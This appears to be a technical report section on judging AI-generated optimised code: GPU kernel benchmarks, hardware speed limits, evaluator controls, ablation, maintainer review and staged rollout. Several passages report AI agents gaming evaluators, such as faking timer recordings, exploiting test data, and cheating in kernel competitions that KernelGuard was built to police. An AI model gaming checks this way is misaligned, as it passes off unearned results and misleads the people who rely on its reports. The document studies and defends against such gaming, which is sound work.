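The 0.88× figure applies to 32-bit numbers. With the 16-bit format bf16, PyTorch uses Tensor Cores by default, so the baseline needs no correction, and GPT-5.5 averaged 1.63× on level 2. Its gains came from merging several operations into one kernel, which reduces memory accesses.

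GPT-5.5's kernels used less peak memory than PyTorch on 82% of level 1 tasks but on only 36% of level 3 tasks, and 28% of its correct kernels used more. A kernel by Gemini 3 Flash rearranged a network's weights in advance to save time. It used 1.81 times the memory and ran at 0.26 times the speed, because NVIDIA's library already handles the rearrangement with almost no overhead.

Some exploits still got past both corrections. Model reviewers flagged six kernels, and the researchers judged four of them to be real exploits. One multiplied the numbers in a table by the wrong values and scored 8.3×. The error barely changed its final answer because that was an average over a billion random products. Another computed running products and stopped when the product reached zero. "Exploit" seems harsh here, since the kernel gives the right answer on all finite inputs, but its 4.3× speedup depends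 on test data that brings the product to zero within about 150 steps.

### Hardware limits and live monitoring

A processor's specifications set a minimum time for any task:

T_min = max(arithmetic operations / peak arithmetic speed, bytes moved / peak memory speed)

The ReLU task reads and writes 4,096 × 393,216 numbers of 4 bytes each, a total of 12.9 GB in both directions. An H100 processor moves at most 3.35 TB per second, so the task takes at least 3.8 milliseconds. PyTorch needs about 7 milliseconds on that chip, according to the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab. No real ReLU kernel can be twice as fast as PyTorch, so a score of 374× is impossible.

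*SOL-ExecBench*, NVIDIA's set of 235 tasks from 124 AI models, builds this limit into the score:

score = (T_base − T_min) / ((T − T_min) + (T_base − T_min))

A kernel as fast as the baseline scores 0.5, and one at the limit scores 1. If the baseline takes 100 microseconds and the limit is 50, a kernel that takes 75 scores 0.67. A time below the limit triggers an inspection. In NVIDIA's own runs, the evaluator flagged 14.5% of agents' submissions for reward hacking. One submission recorded a sequence of GPU commands and did the computation during the recording, which satisfied the correctness check. The recording was empty, so replaying it for the timer took almost no time.

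A kernel's distance from the limit also gives a better idea of how much faster it could get than its speedup over PyTorch does. Across these tasks, the two measures had almost no correlation (0.10). On production workloads from Alibaba, Yang and colleagues found that even good kernels performed far below the limit.

A kernel can beat the computed limit without skipping work. *Omokage* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on writing 30 kernels each, and 103 correct solutions beat the limit while keeping the original algorithm. In 66 of them, the model had moved work to narrower number formats on faster units and kept the result accurate. The other 37 reused data for several steps before writing it back to memory. The limits were calculated for full-precision arithmetic on ordinary cores, with a trip to memory at each step. If a kernel beats the limit, an evaluator should therefore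 hold it for inspection instead of rejecting it. Many wrong kernels also stay well within the limit, as the softmax kernel that scored 1.741× seems to have done.

New exploits keep appearing when people and agents can study the evaluator. *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard* (Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues) describes a defence for live kernel-writing competitions whose evaluation code is public. KernelGuard applies fixed rules and hardware limits, then has an LLM look for anything suspicious. Findings the LLM is confident of become new fixed rules, which take little compute to run. The share of hacked submissions fell from 3.45% of 141,800 to 0.37% of 40,998. Because this before-and-after comparison counts only recognised hacks, some of the fall could reflect exploits that became harder to spot.

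Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents* that their reported speedups would have been up to 1.9 times too high without such checks.

### Two results that seem to disagree

In July 2026, KernelBench-Verified found that no model beat PyTorch on average. In September, Agarwal and colleagues verified speedups on 22 of 56 tasks, with a median of 1.235×. They had measured different things:

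| | *KernelBench-Verified* | Agarwal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | GPT-5.5, best of five attempts | GPT-5.6 |
| Tasks | 247, all levels | 56, single operations |
| Language and format | CUDA, 32-bit | Triton, 16-bit |
| Baseline | PyTorch with TF32, one operation at a time | Fastest of three, including PyTorch's compiler |
| Headline figure | 0.88×, mean over all correct kernels | 1.235×, median over the 22 winners |
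| Share of tasks with a gain | 53% | 39% |

On the one statistic that both report, the order is reversed, with GPT-5.5 beating its baseline more often than the newer GPT-5.6. This is probably because GPT-5.6's baseline was PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, which already merges operations and is harder to beat.

The choice of average matters just as much. Suppose a model writes correct kernels for two tasks, one running at 1.5× the baseline's speed and the other at 0.5×. The geometric mean over both is 0.87×, while the median over the winners is 1.5×. An owner would install only the faster kernel and keep the old code for the other task, which gives a geometric mean of 1.22×. *DataKernelBench* (2026) scores kernels this way, crediting wrong or slow ones with the baseline's time because nobody would adopt them. If the 22 winners had all run at 1.235× and the other 34 tasks had kept their old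 code, the mean over all 56 would be about 1.09×.

### Newer models and longer searches

The models in KernelBench-Verified never saw a test result, whereas an optimisation loop can learn from thousands. Those models are also old by now. *AI as a Compiler* (2026) had several models write the same matrix multiplication in low-level GPU code and compared its speed with that of code from the compiler for Triton, a widely used kernel language. GPT-5.5's code ran at 0.87× the speed of the compiler's code, GPT-5.6 Sol's at 0.97× and GPT-6 Astra's at 1.00×.

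The strongest result comes from *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which a team at Amazon ran over a thousand Claude Opus 5.5 agents at once on the SOL-ExecBench tasks. On the 209 tasks with public results, their kernels averaged a 4.40× speedup over the benchmark's baseline, which is itself an optimised program, and only two were slower than it. NVIDIA's site timed the kernels. The team's own processors ran at a higher clock speed, which inflated the speedup to 5.30×, compared with 4.47× on the official basis.

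The search tested each new best kernel on extra input sizes and extreme values. One kernel for an attention block reached a 5.73× speedup and passed every official test, but its rounding errors grew too large at larger sizes. Fixing it cut the speedup to 4.17×. The search then built on the repaired version and eventually reached 15.20×, so in this case the stricter tests didn't limit the speedup for long. They ran on only 2.6% of candidates, because only new best kernels needed them.

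Whole networks are harder to speed up than single kernels. *KernelOPT* (2026) ran its search on KernelBench's 50 level 3 tasks and improved 11 of them, for an average speedup of 1.07× with the rest counted at 1×. Several kernels that were faster in isolation made little or no difference to the speed of the whole model.

The gain also depends on how much work people have already put into the baseline. *KernelShift* (Huang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on Arm processors instead of GPUs. The best agents' kernels ran at 2.74× the speed of a general-purpose library but only 0.70× that of kernels Arm's engineers had tuned by hand. On GPUs, the machine-checked LARK kernels of Zhang and colleagues beat torch.compile on 14 of 17 tasks and the fastest vendor library on 11 of the 14 tasks where one existed. They were slower than the vendor's library on batched matrix multiplication.

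### What share of the workload a kernel can affect

Amdahl's law says that speeding up part of a program helps only in proportion to the time that part takes. If operation i accounts for a share sᵢ of the running time and becomes σᵢ times as fast, the total time falls by

Σ sᵢ(1 − 1/σᵢ)

A 1.235× speedup saves 0.6% if the operation takes 3% of the time, and 7.6% if it takes 40%.

Agarwal and colleagues measured these shares in seven workloads. They treated matrix multiplication, attention and convolution as already optimal, because highly tuned libraries handle them, and counted only the remaining work that generated kernels could plausibly improve. The last column below shows the speedup of the whole workload if that work took no time.

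| Workload | Share that new kernels could affect | Upper limit on speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 70 billion parameters, inference | 8.9% | 1.10× |
| Qwen, 14 billion parameters, inference | 16.8% | 1.20× |
| ResNet-50 (images), inference | 46.1% | 1.86× |
| ResNet-50, training | 55.3% | 2.24× |
| DLRM (recommendations), inference | 58.2% | 2.39× |

To estimate a realistic gain for recommendation systems, the researchers wrote 12 new tasks of that kind. GPT-5.6 won on five, with a median of 1.552×. The expected saving is therefore

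0.582 × 5/12 × (1 − 1/1.552) = 8.6%

This assumes that wins are spread evenly over the running time, but a single kernel takes 37.4% of it. Speeding up that kernel alone by 1.552× would save 13% of the running time. If the model doesn't speed it up, the expected saving from the other kernels is about 3%. For the 70-billion-parameter language model, the paper's table gives an estimated saving of 1.3%, which uses the win rate and speedup from the recommendation tasks. With the KernelBench figures, the estimate is 0.7%.

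The weak point of the analysis is its assumption that tuned libraries can't be beaten. AlphaEvolve sped up one of Google's matrix-multiplication kernels, and some of the LARK kernels beat vendor libraries too. On Arm processors, Huang and colleagues measured a 1.3–1.6× speedup in the prompt-processing stage of two language models. The 8.9% will grow as models learn to beat more of these libraries. Some gains will disappear when the kernels are installed in complete models, as Oliaro and colleagues found with kernels written by agents. The shares come from one type of GPU and one batch size per workload, so a team should profile its own workload before starting a search.

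The checks in this example each catch a different error:

| Check | Error it catches | Cost | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five random inputs, one size | Most arithmetic mistakes | Seconds | Misses 16.9% of detectable faults |
| Varied input values | ReLU that returns its input | A few more runs | Faults at other sizes; extreme values can fail correct kernels |
| Relative error | Softmax that returns zeros | One formula | Mistakes that average out |
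| Varied sizes, 64-bit reference | Wrong padding, dropped leftovers | Slow reference runs | Sizes and values nobody tried |
| Baseline with TF32 | "Gains" from a library setting | One line of code and new timings | Compiled or hand-tuned code may be faster still |
| Peak memory | Speed bought with memory | One measurement per kernel | Doesn't show memory traffic |
| Hardware limit | Impossible speeds | One calculation per task | Believable fakes; some correct kernels beat the limit |
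| Live monitoring | Timer tampering, new exploits | LLM calls and upkeep of the rules | Exploits that nobody recognises |
| Profile of the whole workload | Fast kernels that barely matter | One profiling run | Shares change with hardware and batch size |

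## Testing the evaluator and approving the winning program

Many of the checks in the GPU example exist because a wrong kernel had passed an earlier evaluator. A team can find some gaps like these in its evaluator before the search starts by running it on programs whose quality the team already knows. After the search, the team has to decide whether the winning program should replace working code.

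### Programs with a known verdict

Engineers call these programs controls. A positive control is a correct program that the evaluator should pass, and a negative control is a faulty one that it should fail. For the online shop's top-k function, a basic set might look like this:

| Control | Example | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Existing program | Unchanged copy | Passes at about 1.0× |
| Correct program with another design | Orders tied products differently | Passes |
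| Known slowdown | Existing program plus a 5% delay | Passes at about 0.95× |
| No work | Returns an empty list, or the first ten products | Fails |
| Near-miss | Keeps only four products per block | Fails |
| Cheat | Looks for the stored answers | Fails |

The correct programs should differ in design as well as wording, to expose over-strict tests like those OpenAI found in its audits. Older versions of the code, library routines and an engineer's slow but simple rewrite make good positive controls. Negative controls can come from bugs the team has fixed, from mutation testing, or from wrong programs that won earlier searches.

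Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, used controls to audit the evaluators of several benchmarks for AI agents. They turned each task's reference solution into near-misses, by removing a step or slightly changing a value, and into correct variants, by adding a harmless step. The third kind of control was an attempt that did nothing. On τ²-bench, which tests customer-service agents, the evaluator gave the right verdict on every control for 89 of 146 tasks. On 33 others it accepted at least one near-miss, and it rejected only 53% of near-misses on average. On 23 tasks it gave full marks to the attempt that did nothing. It never rejected a correct variant.

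The controls also need checking. Zhang and colleagues delete one check from the evaluator and run the controls again. If no verdict changes, none of the controls was testing that check. They also run everything three times to see whether the verdicts are stable. One benchmark in their audit, MCP-Atlas, uses an LLM as its evaluator, which gave different verdicts on 72 of 500 tasks when it graded the same answer twice.

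A program that the team broke on purpose may still be correct. On Terminal-Bench, Zhang and colleagues cut short the reference scripts or corrupted their output. The official tests accepted 44 of the 133 altered versions, but a manual check found that 34 of those 44 still met every requirement. In *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026), 24 of the 132 planted faults were also harmless, so a sound checker was right to ignore them. Excluding them raised one checker's detection rate from 47.7% to 58.3%.

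Defects in an evaluator are easy to mistake for defects in the program it tests. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes 28 defects in its own graders, 24 of which rejected correct work. In all but one case, the researchers had at first blamed the model. Two defects accepted wrong work. Because of one of these, a 134-line program received full marks on a fluid-dynamics task, although it simulated nothing and only evaluated formulas printed in the task's specification.

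### Estimating the two error rates

The calculation that limits a candidate's failure rate after clean random tests also works for the evaluator. If the evaluator passed 5% of wrong programs of some kind, the chance that it rejects all of 60 independent ones would be

0.95⁶⁰ = 4.6%

So if none of the 60 passes, the team can say with 95% confidence that the false acceptance rate for that kind of fault is below about 5%. The limit rises quickly if any of them do pass:

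| Wrong programs that pass, out of 60 | Observed rate | Upper limit, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4.9% |
| 1 | 1.7% | 7.7% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 12.4% |

If a control passes and the team repairs the evaluator, the team needs new controls for the next estimate, because the old ones guided the repair.

The same calculation works for false rejections, but correct programs with different designs are harder to collect. If the evaluator accepts all of 20 such programs, its false rejection rate could still be as high as 14%. The controls also have to be independent, so 60 copies of one bug with different variable names count as one program. If the team spreads its 60 wrong programs evenly over four kinds of fault, rejecting them all only shows that the false acceptance rate for each kind is below about 18%.

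A limit of 5% may be too loose for a long search. If 300 of 6,000 candidates are wrong and fast, the evaluator has to accept fewer than 1 in 300 wrong programs for the team to expect fewer than one to get through. To show that it does, the team would need to test it on about 900 wrong programs and see it reject them all. Few teams will write that many by hand, but an LLM or a mutation tool can produce them.

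None of this covers exploits that nobody has imagined. The limit applies to programs like the 60 in the sample, which the team chose based on faults it already knew about. A search produces a different mix of candidates, and selection favours whatever the evaluator misses. In Li and colleagues' audit of GPU kernel validators, the static scan did far better on planted violations than on others, and including the planted ones in the comparison moved the validator with that scan from second place to first.

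A team can look for unknown exploits by giving an agent the evaluator's source code and asking it to score well without doing the task. Zhang and colleagues did something similar with the 82 evaluators of a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam. Their agent suspected 723 defects, and a second agent dismissed most of them. The researchers tested 70 of the rest by running an actual program and confirmed 36 defects on 27 tasks. One evaluator checked only five totals in a set of processed transactions, so it gave full marks to a program that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer". A team can also find exploits by running a short trial search and closely inspecting the top-scoring programs. Neither method gives a probability that no exploits remain.

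### How well test suites separate correct patches from wrong ones

*SWEPATCHTEST* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) applies the same idea on a large scale. The benchmark has 619 bug-fixing tasks, each with about 45 correct patches and 89 wrong ones written by coding agents. A model reads the bug report and writes a test suite, which the researchers run on every patch.

The usual way to judge such a suite is to check that it fails on the buggy program and passes on the official fix. SWEPatchTest also measures how many of the other correct patches it accepts and how many wrong ones it rejects. The last column below counts only the tasks on which the suite made no mistake at all:

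| Author of the tests | Fails on the bug, passes the official fix | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | No mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 89% | 50% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65% | 84% | 62% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68% | 86% | 67% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 33% | 80% | 41% | 6.0% |

The last column is a very strict standard. With 133 patches per task, a suite that judged each one correctly 98% of the time, independently, would get every patch right on only 7% of tasks. Lu and colleagues also left out tasks that were easy for most models. The two columns before it are more useful to someone building an evaluator. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests were the best at rejecting wrong patches, but they rejected or failed to judge half of the correct ones.

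Some of these mistakes are debatable, because a patch counts as correct if it passes the official tests. One task concerned a Caddy web server setting that lists network addresses. The official tests check the order of the addresses, but GPT-5.6 Sol's test did not, so it accepted a wrong patch. It also required an error when the list was empty, so it rejected a correct patch. The bug report mentions neither the order of the addresses nor empty lists.

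A team that optimises existing code can copy the method by keeping a pool of old candidate programs whose verdicts an engineer has confirmed. The team then scores each new version of the evaluator separately on how many correct programs it accepts and how many wrong programs it rejects. Both scores are needed because an evaluator that rejects every program would get a perfect score on rejections alone.

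### Finding the source of a gain

Before anyone reviews a winning program, it helps to know which of its changes matter. The standard method, called ablation, is to undo one change at a time and measure again. Here are invented timings for a new version of the shop's search service with four changes:

| Version | Time per query |
|---|---|
| Existing program | 100 ms |
| Winner | 70 ms |
| Winner without the new top-k routine | 88 ms |
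| Winner without the cache of recent queries | 82 ms |
| Winner without the larger buffer | 70 ms |
| Winner without the reordered loop | 70 ms |
| Winner without the buffer or the loop | 76 ms |

Removing either the buffer or the loop alone doesn't slow the program, but removing both makes it 6 milliseconds slower, because either one is enough to get that saving. The team should therefore remove one change, leave it out, and measure the smaller program before trying to remove the next. It also has to repeat the correctness checks after each removal, since a change that doesn't improve speed may fix a bug that another change introduced.

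The table shows that the cache saves 12 milliseconds on the test workload. It will save as much in production only if customers repeat each other's queries as often as the test queries repeat, so that is the next thing to check. If the table shows that most of a gain comes from one small change, an engineer can make that change by hand and discard the rest.

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* examined where gains come from in general. Its dataset, EvoTrace (May 2026), records 121 searches of 100 rounds each, run by four optimisation systems on six mathematical problems and ten programming-contest problems. An LLM sorted every edit into one or more of nine types. People also labelled 200 of the edits without seeing the LLM's labels, and the two sets of labels agreed well.

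The most common type of edit changed a numerical constant. Edits that changed the program's structure or made it more efficient were rarer, but their odds of raising the score were about 1.6 times as high. Edits that brought in an outside library had 3.6 times the odds, though there were only 104 of them and the LLM's labels for this type were unreliable. About 30% of the lines that a typical search added were identical to lines it had deleted earlier.

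The researchers then tested how much of the final score simple tuning could explain. They took 36 programs from partway through the searches and let a standard optimiser adjust the constants, with 24 evaluations per program. This improved 22 of them. Of the 15 tuned programs they could compare with the final winner of the same search, 13 matched or beat it. On one geometry problem, the search had reached a score of 0.521 after 100 rounds, while tuning an intermediate program reached 0.886.

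This suggests an extra baseline that takes little effort to add. The team can tune the constants of the existing program with the same evaluator, then measure how much better the winning program still is. If the difference is small, the team may prefer the tuned program, because new constants in old code are much easier to review than a new program. The evidence is thin, however, because it comes from 15 programs on mathematical problems. Tuned constants can also overfit to the measured workload as easily as other changes can.

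EvoTrace also shows that typically only four to six edits separated the starting program from the final best one. A team that has saved every candidate can therefore re-time the winner's ancestors in an hour or two and see at which edit the gain appeared.

### What maintainers reject

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published the most direct comparison of tests with human review. It recruited four active maintainers of open-source Python projects (two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest) to review 296 AI-written patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The patches came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch into the project, without being told whether a person or an AI had written it.

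They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68%. METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 0.68, so a model with 34% approval scores 50%. Approval rates were 34.9 percentage points below the automated tests' pass rates before this adjustment and 24.2 points below after it. These gaps imply that the tests passed about 58% of patches on average, while maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

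The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches that had passed the tests:

- **Code quality.** The patch was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. GPT-5 did worse on this than the Claude models.
- **Damage to other code.** The patch fixed the issue but broke something else.
- **Core functionality.** The patch didn't solve the problem, or contained a bug.

A better evaluator could catch many patches of the last two kinds, but people mostly have to judge code quality. The mix of reasons for rejection changed with newer models. Claude Opus 4's patches were approved only slightly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many of them failed only on quality, where the earlier model's had failed the tests.

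The adjustment is uncertain because it depends on only 47 human patches. With that sample, the true approval rate for human work could plausibly be between 55% and 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

The study has other limits, most of which METR states. All five models are now old. Each had a single attempt, whereas a human developer normally gets comments and revises. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks, and they may have recognised some of the human patches. They also ignored missing tests, which favoured the AI. METR does not claim the models were incapable of passing review, and it expects better prompting could fix many of the problems. The tasks were also all bug fixes, with human patches averaging about 17 lines, while an evolved program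 can be several times as long as the one it replaces.

### Optimised code in production at Google

Google has published figures for performance changes specifically. Lin, Maas and colleagues (2025), in *ECO*, describe a system that looks for known kinds of inefficiency across Google's C++ code and has an LLM rewrite them. It has no evolutionary loop, but its changes face the same approval problem. Each one must pass the automated tests, then a review by the LLM itself, then a review by the engineers who own the code. These are the outcomes for three kinds of change:

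| Outcome | Unnecessary copies | Repeated lookups | Lists that grow piecemeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed automated validation | 16% | 37% | 20% |
| Rejected by a code owner | 36% | 47% | 23% |
| Accepted after discussion | 7% | 10% | 16% |
| Accepted without discussion | 40% | 5% | 41% |
| Accepted, then rolled back | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Code owners rejected 43% of the first kind of change that reached them, 75% of the second and 29% of the third, even though the changes were small, were made inside one company and had passed every automated check. Lin and colleagues used Gemini Pro 1.0 for these evaluations, and a current model would probably do better.

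Reviewers also made mistakes. One rejected a correct change that reserved space for exactly two items, although a later line in the same code required the list to have two. Another replaced a correct change with their own, which greatly increased processor use and had to be reverted. The team should time the final version after review, because a reviewer's edits can remove the gain.

Google accepted more than 6,400 of these changes, saving the equivalent of several hundred thousand processor cores, and rolled back fewer than 0.5% of them. This is good evidence that tests, review and monitoring can work together at scale. But the average change was only about four lines long, and a rollback happens only when somebody notices a problem.

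### Releasing the winner in stages

Once a program has passed review, the team can limit the damage from any remaining faults by releasing it gradually.

1. **Shadow traffic.** The shop sends a copy of each live query to the new program, compares its answer with the old program's, and throws the new answer away. Customers see no difference. The new program must not write to the real database or send emails while this goes on. If a million independent queries produce no unexplained mismatch, the rate of wrong answers for that mix of queries is probably below three in a million. Shadow runs are less reliable for timing, because the two programs may share caches and compete for memory.

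2. **A small share of live traffic.** The new program then answers, say, 1% of real queries, while another 1% goes to the old program on identical machines. Comparing these two groups is fairer than comparing today with yesterday. Small groups need time, though. With 10,000 queries a day in each, an error rate that doubles from 0.1% to 0.2% means about 20 errors instead of 10, which could easily be chance. After four days the figures are about 80 and 40, and the difference is clear.

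3. **Automatic rollback.** Before the release, the team sets limits on errors, tail latency and memory, and the system switches back to the old program if the new one exceeds any of them. This works only if the old program can still read any data that the new one has written.

4. **Monitoring.** At Google, a profiler samples running programs across the whole fleet. Lin and colleagues check whether processor use falls as more machines receive a change, and alerts on performance-sensitive functions warn them of regressions. Each stage should last long enough to include the busiest hours of the week, since a slow memory leak may take days to show.

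Rollback limits don't detect answers that are wrong but look normal. The faulty top-k function that loses good kettles never crashes, and it responds faster than the old one. To catch such faults, the shop can keep sending a small sample of queries to both programs for some weeks after the full release and compare the answers.

### From evidence to action

| Evidence | Action |
|---|---|
| A known-bad program passes the evaluator | Repair the evaluator before searching; if the search is running, pause it and rescore the stored programs |
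| A known-good program fails | Loosen the check, then run the negative controls again |
| The gain disappears in fresh timings | Keep the existing program |
| Tuned constants explain most of the gain | Put the new constants in the existing program and test that |
| The gain is real, but nobody can explain it | Undo changes one at a time; don't release until someone understands the result |
| The gain is real, but the code is hard to maintain | Have an engineer rewrite the part that matters |
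| Shadow traffic shows a mismatch outside the permitted differences | Stop the release and add the case to the tests |
| The new program exceeds a limit on live traffic | Roll back automatically, then investigate |
| The gain in production is much smaller than measured | Keep the program only if the smaller gain justifies its upkeep; correct the workload before the next search |

### When review costs more than the gain

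Generating candidates is now very cheap. Lin and colleagues estimate that 10,000 changes would cost about $3,000 in model use, or 30 cents each. An engineer's time costs far more, so a team should estimate the benefit before it asks anyone to read a winner:

expected benefit = chance of approval × yearly saving × years in use

Suppose the shop spends €50,000 a year on processors for its search service, and the winning program would save 3%, or €1,500 a year. If the shop expects to use the code for two years and reviewers approve half of such programs, the expected benefit is €1,500. Review and a staged release take four working days at €600 each, or €2,400, so the shop should leave its code alone. It would break even at a saving of 4.8%. A company that spends €5 million a year on processors would break even at about 0.05%.

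Upkeep makes the new code even harder to justify. If maintaining it takes one extra working day a year, the shop's yearly saving falls from €1,500 to €900. A rare but expensive failure can matter even more, particularly in code that handles payments or personal data.

ECO limits reviewing work by normally considering only functions that use at least 0.1% of a program's processor time. Even so, code owners read about four proposals for each accepted change to lookups, compared with fewer than two for each accepted change to copies or lists. The lookup changes also saved less per line of code.

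A stricter automatic gate can also reduce the need for review, but it rejects some real improvements. Li and colleagues compared their audit with the six existing validators on a fixed pool of 232 GPU tasks. The validators approved a kernel for 40–91% of the tasks, and 15–41% of those kernels were unsafe by the study's labels. The audit approved a kernel for 27% of the tasks, and at most 3.2% of those kernels were unsafe.

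The balance may also worsen over time. Lin and colleagues report that as ECO fixed the simple inefficiencies, the remaining opportunities required more complex changes and produced more false leads. They have started using AI agents to filter out false leads earlier.
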